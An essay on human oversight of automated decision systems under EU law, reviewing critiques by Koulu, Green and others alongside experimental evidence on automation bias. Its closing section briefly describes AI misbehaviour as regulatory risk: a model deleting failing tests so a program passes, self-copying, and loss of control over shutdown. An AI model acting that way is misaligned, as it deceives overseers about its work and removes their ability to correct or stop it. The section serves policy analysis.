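*Human Control over Automation*, by the Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu (2020), appeared a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It examines the Commission's 2018 strategy, the expert group's ethics guidelines and the 2019 communication that supported them. Koulu uses a method developed by Carol Bacchi, which assumes that a proposed solution shows what its supporters think is wrong. If a city responds to road deaths by giving pedestrians reflective vests, it treats poor visibility as the problem and leaves speed limits out of the discussion. The researcher asks what the solution assumes, what it leaves out, and whether the problem could be described differently.

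The Commission and its expert group both propose human oversight as a solution. In the 2018 strategy, the Commission worried mainly about a lack of trust and accountability. The expert group feared that AI would threaten human autonomy and that people would not use AI they distrusted. Oversight solves these problems only if people can understand complex systems and if seeing a mistake is enough to prevent harm. Koulu found no discussion of whether overseers can do their job, when they should intervene or what expertise they need.

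Her method can uncover assumptions in a text, but it cannot show how oversight works in a real office. She relies on earlier research for the finding that people are poor at monitoring machines and does not test it herself.

### From the Fitts list to the ironies of automation

Some of that research began with air traffic control. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts published eleven statements about which tasks suit humans and which suit machines. He thought humans were better at perception, judgement, improvisation and long-term memory, and machines at speed, power, computation, repetition, short-term memory and doing several things at once. Engineers used this "Fitts list" to divide work between humans and machines.

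Koulu accepts that Fitts's list suited the technology of its time, but objects that European policymakers still treat humans and machines as separate, each with their own abilities, and then put the human in charge. The expert group wrote of "the allocation of functions between humans and AI systems", a phrase that could have come from Fitts's field. But in the same passage it also wanted AI to "augment, complement and empower" human skills, which sounds more like cooperation.

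Oversight assumes that the overseer has a judgement of her own, separate from the software's output. If a caseworker in a benefits office sees a high fraud score before she opens the file, she may read an untidy bank statement as suspicious because of the score. Neither she nor anyone else can then say how much of her decision came from the software.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. People do both badly, and automation also removes the easy work that kept them in practice. A caseworker who calculated benefits by hand for ten years may notice that a figure looks wrong, while a successor who has only approved the software's figures may not. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies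 the same reasoning to the AI Act and argues that AI now does the work that kept overseers competent.

Bainbridge expected that complex systems would always need people, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component.

The expert group did ask about overreliance on AI in its assessment list, though not about how many mistakes overseers miss, so it is a little too strong to say that European policymakers ignored this research.

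### AI as the actor

Koulu also examined the grammar of the three texts, in which AI systems "display intelligent behaviour", take actions and need data to improve, while the people who choose the data and sell the product hardly appear. This makes errors seem to come from the technology itself, as if AI were a natural force rather than something companies build. The Commission's 2018 list of legal remedies was correspondingly short, covering product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but not competition law, which can influence how companies develop AI.

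When developers and managers are out of view, the nearest operator is left to protect everyone else and may take the blame for failures, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

The grammatical evidence is the weakest part of the argument. Any definition of AI is likely to have AI as its subject, and the expert group did refer to "the human beings behind" the systems, in a sentence that Koulu herself quotes. Her observation about the overseer is more convincing, because these texts do not specify a job title, workload or employer for the human in control.

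She reasons that officials recommend a safeguard with such well-known limits either because they are wrong about what it can do or because it serves another purpose. She suspects that the purpose is legitimacy. The law attributes decisions to persons, and even treats companies as persons in order to do so. Having a human somewhere in the process makes an automated decision look like one the law recognises, and so helps to justify more automation.

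This does not strictly follow, because officials may have thought an imperfect check better than none. But EU law contains an example of the pattern. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, discusses the Digital Services Act, under which online platforms must involve qualified staff when users complain about a removed post. The rule implies that a platform may automate everything before the complaint, so a user who never complains may have no contact with a human.

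### When oversight becomes a legal concept

In 2020, when human oversight was still only a policy idea, Koulu warned that it would be harder to question once it became law. Anyone can ask in a political debate whether oversight works. A man refused housing benefit can argue in court that the caseworker lacked the training the law requires, but he will not succeed by arguing that no training would be enough, because the legislature has already decided to rely on trained overseers.

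She also explained that the idea tempts lawmakers because they can create a right to human oversight and developers can build a button for it, which is much easier than a long public argument about who gains power from automation.

When lawmakers postponed Article 14 in 2026, they didn't change its wording. This fits her earlier warning but doesn't prove it, since they may have been satisfied with the wording.

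Debate over human oversight has continued outside the courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor published a paper titled *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. Schwemer and Koivisto argue that the tasks in Article 14 of the AI Act presume "almost superhuman capacities".

### A procedure that is easy to verify

In a second article, *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, which covers courts and public offices, Koulu (2020) warned that oversight could become an "empty procedural shell". Such oversight is attractive because it is easy to verify, since the computer records that someone pressed the button. But the record may be the same whether the official glanced at the file or telephoned the applicant. The Commission's White Paper had suggested that only a human should reject a social security application, but it did not explain how the human and the software should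 interact to make the rejection fairer.

Koulu names two things a human can add. The first is discretion, the freedom to treat an unusual case differently, such as when a claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital. The second is an encounter in which the person affected feels heard. Research on courts suggests that people value the chance to speak their mind as well as a written judgment.

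Automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system, because the designers decide in advance which exceptions it will recognise. If they didn't think of hospital stays, the official who approves a refusal may have no field for recording them. Turning officials into overseers could therefore speed up the loss of the judgement that was supposed to make them valuable.

She acknowledges that officials have long followed internal guidelines and that many routine decisions never involved much thought. A human adds most in unusual cases, which suggests concentrating staff time on those instead of requiring a signature on every file.

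### How a human check can protect a bad system

The American scholar Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, among them the Commission's draft of the AI Act. He found three approaches:

| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human may be enough to avoid the rule |
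| Insists on human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | Officials often override software for the worse |
| Requires "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | None of the policies sets a standard for what is meaningful |

The counts do not show how common each approach is, because ten of the documents concern American risk assessment tools chosen for being controversial. The objection to Article 22 has also been somewhat weaker since 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be an automated decision.

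Green first argues that people cannot reliably oversee the software, a claim that experiments can test. He then argues that promising oversight is itself harmful. An agency may want to use software that people suspect is inaccurate or biased, so it promises that a human will have the final say. The criticism dies down, although the software has not changed. If the human then fails to catch its errors, the promise has deprived the public of its best chance to object.

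In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. He argues that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it has to be good enough to justify the change, whatever discretion the judge has. He is right that discretion cannot make up for a poor score, but the ruling is less contradictory than he suggests, since a score could properly decide a close case and still have made no difference to Loomis's sentence.

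Similarly, Green argues that if an agency expects its staff to overrule the software often, it should improve the software or stop using it. Suppose a benefits system regularly counts one payslip twice. Correcting the program protects every claimant, while a caseworker protects only those whose files she reads carefully. The argument is weaker where a person knows something that no database contains, such as why a claimant stopped answering letters. Green would not use software for decisions that need much discretion unless research shows that it helps.

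Oversight also shifts responsibility. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of a program that helps decide how much support jobseekers get, but when critics pointed to its limits, it called the program only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but considers the people who sold and chose the system more responsible.

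Even perfect oversight would not help if a system's purpose were wrong. An overseer who removed every false match from a facial recognition system would make it more accurate, and so easier to defend as a way to follow people around a city.

He would replace the present rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish its reasons, along with evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and decide better with it. It could test this first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, decides on surveillance technology.

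This is close to the EESC's 2017 position that people should decide "if, when and how" to use AI. The critique is therefore much more damaging to human-in-the-loop than to human-in-command in its original sense.

### Humanwashing

Companies can exploit the same reassurance in their marketing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" with greenwashing. A supplier mentions a human to make its product look safe, without disclosing what that person does or whether their involvement helps.

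They trace part of the problem to the word "loop". In a remotely controlled robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. A person who can change those instructions is in a loop. Software that ranks job applicants has no such circuit, since the information comes from many sources and the decision does not routinely return to them. The everyday meaning adds to the confusion, because someone kept "in the loop" receives information but isn't expected to act on it. A company could therefore describe a manager who only receives a weekly report as a "human in the loop".

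Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human involved helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect that person is supposed to have, and whether there is any evidence of that effect. A buyer could email these questions to a supplier.

The paper does not measure how common humanwashing is, and a survey asking people who work with AI how often they overrule it is still only planned. The paper also overstates the legal consequences by suggesting that people lose all GDPR protection once a human is involved. A rejected applicant loses the specific protection of Article 22 if the human's involvement is real, but she can still ask for a copy of her data, for example.

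### What the AI Act answers

The AI Act became law four years after Koulu wrote her first article, and it meets several of her objections at least in part.

| Objection | What the Act does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers overlook how badly people monitor machines | Names automation bias | Requires providers only to enable awareness of it |
| Nobody describes the overseer | Requires competence, training, authority and support | Sets no minimum level for any of them |
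| Developers and organisations are missing | Places duties on providers and deployers | Does not make the deployer responsible for awareness of automation bias |
| Oversight serves to justify automation | Bans some uses whatever the oversight | Does not expressly require proof that overseers catch errors before other uses begin |

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14, which names automation bias, is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other bias, and they found no explanation for the choice in the legislative history. Parliament had earlier gone further in an opinion, where it referred to experiments, warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and lose chances to practise their skills, and said that a human in the loop could not correct the system in every case. This was close to the critics' argument, but the final recitals do not include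 it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the provider has to make overseers aware of automation bias, even though the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where work pressure or a manager's expectations can make it worse. Enforcement is difficult too, because proving that an official relied too much on the software requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to the latest research and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

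The authority requirement is probably the most useful change, because an overseer who is not allowed to say no can only be symbolic. But the Act still assumes that a suitable person can effectively oversee a well-designed system. Koulu questioned that assumption, and requiring training does not resolve her doubt if the training does not work.

### Building distrust into oversight

The best reply to the critics accepts most of their evidence. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the fact that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Democracies face the same problem with politicians and judges, so they keep these offices but add elections, courts and limits on power. People can trust such institutions because the rules do not assume that anyone will behave well.

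He derives six principles from this idea. Applied to the benefits office, they might look like this:

| Principle | In the benefits office | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The office tests whether caseworkers notice planted errors | Nobody may agree on what counts as a fair decision |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors rotate, so they depend less on repeat business | New auditors know the system less well |
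| Collective decisions | Several people review the most serious refusals | Groups can reinforce each other's mistakes |
| Limited competence of institutions | No single auditor has unchecked power | Power may move to a less competent body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can appeal or go to court | Claimants need information about how the oversight worked |
| Transparency | The office publishes the test results | Lay people may not understand them |

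The third principle also depends on details such as the number of reviewers. The Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but Laux thinks a group meant to improve judgement needs at least three. Suppose each reviewer misjudges 10 out of 100 cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring two reviewers to agree to a refusal would stop nearly all unjustified refusals, just as it would stop nearly all false face matches, but it would also block 19 in 100 justified refusals. A majority vote of three would get about 3 in 100 cases wrong, whether or not refusal was justified.

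Laux expects his six principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. He has not tested the principles as a package. He designed them mainly for public bodies, and a small company is unlikely to adopt all six voluntarily. He also wrote before the AI Act was final, and doubted that the draft required anyone to test whether oversight worked.

Still, his reply shows that weak overseers are not in themselves a reason to give up on oversight. It also shifts the burden of proof to organisations. An organisation can show that its oversight is more than symbolic by planting errors, publishing the results and letting people appeal, but not by only naming the person in charge.

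### Legitimacy as a reason for a human decision

Defenders can also agree that human involvement is partly about legitimacy but deny that this is a criticism. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Koulu cites, argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it. On this view, a parent who may lose custody of a child is entitled to a human judge even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes. The judge can listen, be persuaded and give reasons, and has to answer for the result.

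Koulu takes this argument seriously, and it explains why human decisions can matter even where they are no more accurate. But it also sets a demanding standard, because a judge who copies the software's recommendation gives the parent neither a hearing nor a reason. The appearance of legitimacy is much easier to create. Laux points to research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human achieves nothing.

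Schwemer and Koivisto add that familiarity can make human decisions seem better than they are. A biased official is not fairer than a well-tested program just because people are used to biased officials. The legitimacy of a human decision can justify some loss of accuracy in a custody case, but hardly in reading a medical scan, where most patients would rather have the correct result.

The argument also supports some European rules better than others. The GDPR sometimes lets people put their case to a human after an automated decision, and the Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on dismissals. Either rule can give the person affected someone to persuade. The overseer in Article 14 of the AI Act supervises a system and may never speak to anyone it affects, so the value of her role depends much more on whether she catches the system's mistakes.

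## Whether human overseers catch the machine's errors

In experiments, people who check a machine's recommendations usually catch some errors, miss many others, and overturn some correct recommendations. They tend to make better decisions with software than without it, but often do worse than the software alone. The comparison with the software alone matters more for Article 14 of the AI Act, because the overseer's job is to reduce the risks that remain in the system. People do best in settings where they have information that the software lacks.

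### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 recommendations on loan applications, and 50 of them are wrong. A loan officer who catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones leaves 30 in place. If she also overturns 3 per cent of the 950 right ones, she adds 28.5 new errors on average. The bank ends up with 58.5 errors, more than the 50 it would have had without any review. An officer who catches 70 per cent and wrongly overturns 2 per cent leaves 15 errors and adds 19, for a total of 34.

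The general condition is short. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right ones that she overturns. After review, the error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. This is lower than *e* only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or in other words if

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If the machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, human review reduces the total number of errors only when the officer's rate of catching errors is more than 19 times her rate of wrongly overturning correct decisions (0.95 divided by 0.05). An officer who catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of correct decisions has a ratio of about 13, so she adds more errors than she removes. At 70 and 2 per cent, the ratio is 35, and the review helps.

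| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Ratio needed | Errors after review at 40% and 3% | Errors after review at 70% and 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 144 | 76 |
| 50 | 19 | 58.5 | 34 |
| 10 | 99 | 35.7 | 22.8 |

An officer who reduces errors when the software is poor can add them when it is good. If only 10 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, even the more careful officer more than doubles the number of errors.

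The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as overturning a correct recommendation, the ratio needed falls from 19 to 1.9, and both officers are worth having. This may be roughly the case for software that clears patients of cancer, where a missed error can kill the patient and a needless objection usually means another scan.

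### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested human oversight in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants' details came from real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

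Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without a model favoured women and Germans. Those who used the generic model favoured men and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. The fair model removed the bias against men but did not reduce the bias based on nationality.

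However, even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. They followed it too little to gain from its accuracy, but its bias still changed their choices.

The participants' task, adding up numbers, was not much like a job, and only a few euros were at stake. But they were warned about their particular system, which told them more than a general lesson on automation bias would have. EU Policy Lab (2025), which presents the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

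People followed the AI much more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people from an online panel four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Two candidates were White, two came from one other racial group, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was an unqualified candidate included as an attention check. Without AI, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. For well-paid jobs, when a simulated AI recommended only White or only non-White candidates, participants favoured the recommended group about 90 per cent of the time. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

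The four candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, which probably made them follow it more. But discrimination in practice often consists of choices that are each defensible on their own, and the error appears only when somebody counts who got the interviews.

Better software can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect version. If this is common, improving the software hurts oversight in two ways, because reviewers need a higher ratio of catches to false overturns and they also catch fewer errors.

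### Doctors who see the machine's answer

Medical studies can measure missed errors more directly, because researchers usually know the right diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

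A more recent study looks more favourable at first sight. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

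The published counts also imply that the system alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The doctors' final answers were right in 608. In the 92 cases where the system was wrong, the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31, a catch rate of 34 per cent. When the system was right, they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases, or 10 per cent. The first rate is about 3 times the second, but at this system error rate it would have to be 7 times the second for the doctors to make no more errors than the system alone. The doctors did well as users of the software, but as its overseers they would have raised the number of errors from 92 to 128.

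An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, but a real patient may mention something important only when a doctor asks. Results on exam questions therefore do not show that a clinic should remove its doctors.

Sources cited beneath an answer can mislead as well as help. When a physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited sources supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The gap is very large, though the numbers are small.

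*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes another trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those who received recommendations without deliberate errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because all the physicians had taken the training, the trial did not test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

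Specialists sometimes catch most of an AI model's errors. In a cardiology trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented findings, in 6.5 per cent of a model's responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified these, and that the two together made fewer errors overall. One reason may be that a cardiologist can check an invented finding against the scan report, which makes it easier to catch than a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

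### Child protection workers with an algorithm

The best evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from a child protection agency in the United States. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there with 4,681 observations. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care, and they did so in at least 73 per cent of these decisions.

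Among children whose cases came with the algorithm's score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower than in the control group, although the agency investigated the same share of families overall. The workers discussed what had changed in a family rather than simply choosing the highest scores, and they investigated more children who were actually at risk of harm. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

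That estimate is less certain than the drop in admissions, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. The trial also concerned advice more than oversight. The software gave workers a score without recommending an action, and the workers had information about the current report that the software lacked. Both features could be hard to reproduce in an office where one person clicks through finished recommendations.

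### Hundreds of experiments taken together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

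The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone. In one study of bird photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the machine.

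These experiments resemble oversight in one important way, because the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input in more than 95 per cent of the systems. But they mostly involved older AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are included.

It has since reappeared in studies of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

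Results varied so much between experiments that a hospital or a bank cannot use an average of this kind to predict its own results. Still, the average makes it risky to assume that a person and a machine will correct each other's mistakes. Most of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis also lack a figure for the AI alone, so they cannot show whether a human check improved on it.

### What makes overseers better

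The evidence on whether more time helps overseers catch errors is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, concludes from earlier studies that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The evidence about effort is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra work. A form that requires a written reason for every override but none for an approval may therefore lead people to approve too often.

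The Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect physicians from bad advice. Help with individual cases looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians received recommendations, half of which were wrong. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. This is good evidence that the two aids work together, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The traffic light also leaves the overseer partly dependent on other AI models.

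Recording an answer before seeing the machine's gives a reviewer a position to defend, but it does not always stop her from deferring to a wrong answer. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the system was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show how much the order helped. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public, and found automation bias in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in either group. That figure counts only people who switched to wrong advice and leaves out those who failed to act because the system raised no alarm.

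**Authority.** None of these experiments compared overseers who could override the machine with overseers who could not. Overseers clearly need some authority, but formal permission may not be enough. In follow-up interviews, the Joint Research Centre's participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The child protection workers had full discretion and used it well, but the trial did not test whether discretion was the reason.

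The same participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. People probably cannot improve without knowing this, and using a system for longer does not teach them by itself. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when they were told how the algorithm worked.

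Explanations have a mixed record more generally. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 one links them to larger gains over people working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, warns that they can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and software each did the parts of the work they were good at. This is only a correlation, but it suggests giving people their own task instead of a finished answer to approve.

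### What effective oversight needs

Many of these problems arise outside the overseer's own mind. Researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields tried to list them in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), after a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The paper calls oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. At a minimum, this can mean taking over when the system fails. It can also mean detecting errors or, most demanding of all, having people and AI together do better than either alone.

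To achieve this, overseers have to be able to notice a problem and do something about it. The framework divides these abilities into five preconditions, which can each fail separately in the bank:

| Precondition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The information is available | The loan officer sees a score but not the payslips |
| She detects it | A warning about a missing payslip is in a menu that nobody opens |
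| She interprets it correctly | She takes the software's confidence in its answer for the applicant's chance of repaying |
| She is able to act | Her manager has to approve each override |
| An intervention is feasible | The deadline passes before the applicant can send the payslip |

The framework also divides oversight into layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs. Systemic overseers look at results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. Compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. A preference for men, as in the hiring experiment, is for systemic overseers to address, because it is hard to see in a single shortlist.

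Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role revealed that two overseers might each rely on the other. The template is useful for finding such gaps before a system goes live. The framework does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and nobody has yet tested whether organisations that use the template make fewer errors.

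It is nevertheless more complete than Article 14, which mainly lists what an individual overseer must be able to do. An officer could have every ability on that list and still fail because the bank never shows her the payslips.

### What the evidence means for each position

Evidence that overseers miss errors does little to weaken the EESC's original demand that people decide whether to use a system at all, because that decision does not depend on anyone staying alert. To decide properly, directors need figures, including how often the software is wrong and how often their reviewers notice. The evidence does more to weaken the promise of control "at all times", at least if that control relies on people who approve recommendations one by one.

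A more serious problem with graded oversight is that high stakes do not make a reviewer more accurate. The expert group and the Commission wanted stricter supervision where more is at stake, but in the experiments, accuracy depended more on whether people were good at the task themselves and had information of their own. Strict rules for human checks on a dangerous system may therefore do little to catch its errors. The AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias seems especially weak, since warned recruiters and trained doctors still followed bad advice.

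The findings are mostly encouraging for retrospective accountability, because a year's records can reveal bias that reviewers missed. But an applicant who has only her own rejection letter cannot examine those records.

The evidence gives workers some support for a right to human review, provided the reviewer has facts that the software lacks, as the child protection teams did. The worker is often the best person to provide those facts. The evidence is a poor basis for protecting jobs, however, because where software performs better alone, an employer could cite the meta-analyses to argue that keeping people in the process lowers accuracy.

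Critics who call human control symbolic are largely right when people routinely approve finished recommendations. Most of these results fit Bainbridge's doubts about people as monitors and Green's doubts about oversight policies. But people can still add something. In the child protection trial, people with discretion and knowledge of their own appear to have beaten the algorithm. The trial also produced the kind of evidence that Green wanted agencies to have before they use an algorithm.

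### How workplaces could settle the question

Experiments can't establish how well people catch a system's errors in ordinary offices. Most last about an hour and include far more errors than a good system makes. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations given to the treatment group were wrong. Participants who see an error every few minutes may learn to distrust the system, while reviewers who see one a week may stop looking. The experimental figures could therefore be too high or too low.

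A bank could check whether its officers catch the software's errors by drawing a random sample of reviewed cases, including ones where the officer agreed with the software. Independent experts would decide each case without seeing the software's recommendation or the officer's decision. Comparing the experts' answers with the original recommendations gives the software's error rate. Comparing them with the officers' decisions shows how often officers caught those errors and how often they overturned correct recommendations. The bank can do this without denying any customer a human review, because the software's recommendations are already on record.

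To measure the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, the bank needs roughly 100 wrong recommendations. It would have to examine about 2,000 cases if 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and about 10,000 if 1 per cent are. Testing whether human oversight works therefore takes a larger sample when the software is more accurate. Small firms could hardly do this alone, but a provider could pool cases from all its customers.

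The bank could learn what improves oversight by randomly assigning its officers to different ways of working. Some might record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, while others might review 20 cases a day instead of 40. The comparison should run for several months, since attention may fade after the first few weeks.

For some decisions, even experts will not know the right answer. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a hospital can usually learn from later tests whether a patient had cancer. To check whether reviewers catch discrimination, testers could submit pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the name and count how many of the software's unequal recommendations the reviewers correct.

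The case for Article 14 would be strong if studies like these in a range of workplaces found that reviewers usually catch enough errors to outweigh the ones they add. If most reviewers failed to do this, as the physicians in dermatology did, lawmakers would have good reason to rely less on individual reviewers and more on testing systems, monitoring their results and deciding whether to use them.

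## Control over general-purpose models and AI agents

In most experiments on human oversight, people receive one finished recommendation at a time, but an AI agent may complete a whole task without stopping to present one. Two parts of the EU's AI Act apply to agents. One covers companies that develop general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and which other firms build into their products. The other, Article 14, covers the finished system if its purpose is high-risk.

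### Loss of control as a risk to be assessed

*Recital 110*, available from the European Commission, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models. Alignment roughly means that a model does what people want. A misaligned model told to make a program pass all its tests might delete the tests that fail. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and names autonomy and access to tools as factors that influence the risk. Access to tools can increase the risk because an agent connected to a bank account can make a bad payment itself, while a chatbot can only give advice that a person is free to ignore.

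Article 55 sets out the duties of providers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning models capable or widespread enough to cause large-scale harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations during training. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second would reach it in about 12 days. The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, not what people later connect the model to, so an agent with many tools could run on a model below it.

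*Recital 114* and *Recital 115*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explain that providers of these models must evaluate each model before first putting it on the market, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model against cyberattacks and report without undue delay any serious incident that its development or use causes.

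Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 must analyse at least four risks, according to the encyclopedia article of the same name: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. If a risk is too high, the provider must reduce it and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), this will often require methods that are at least state of the art.

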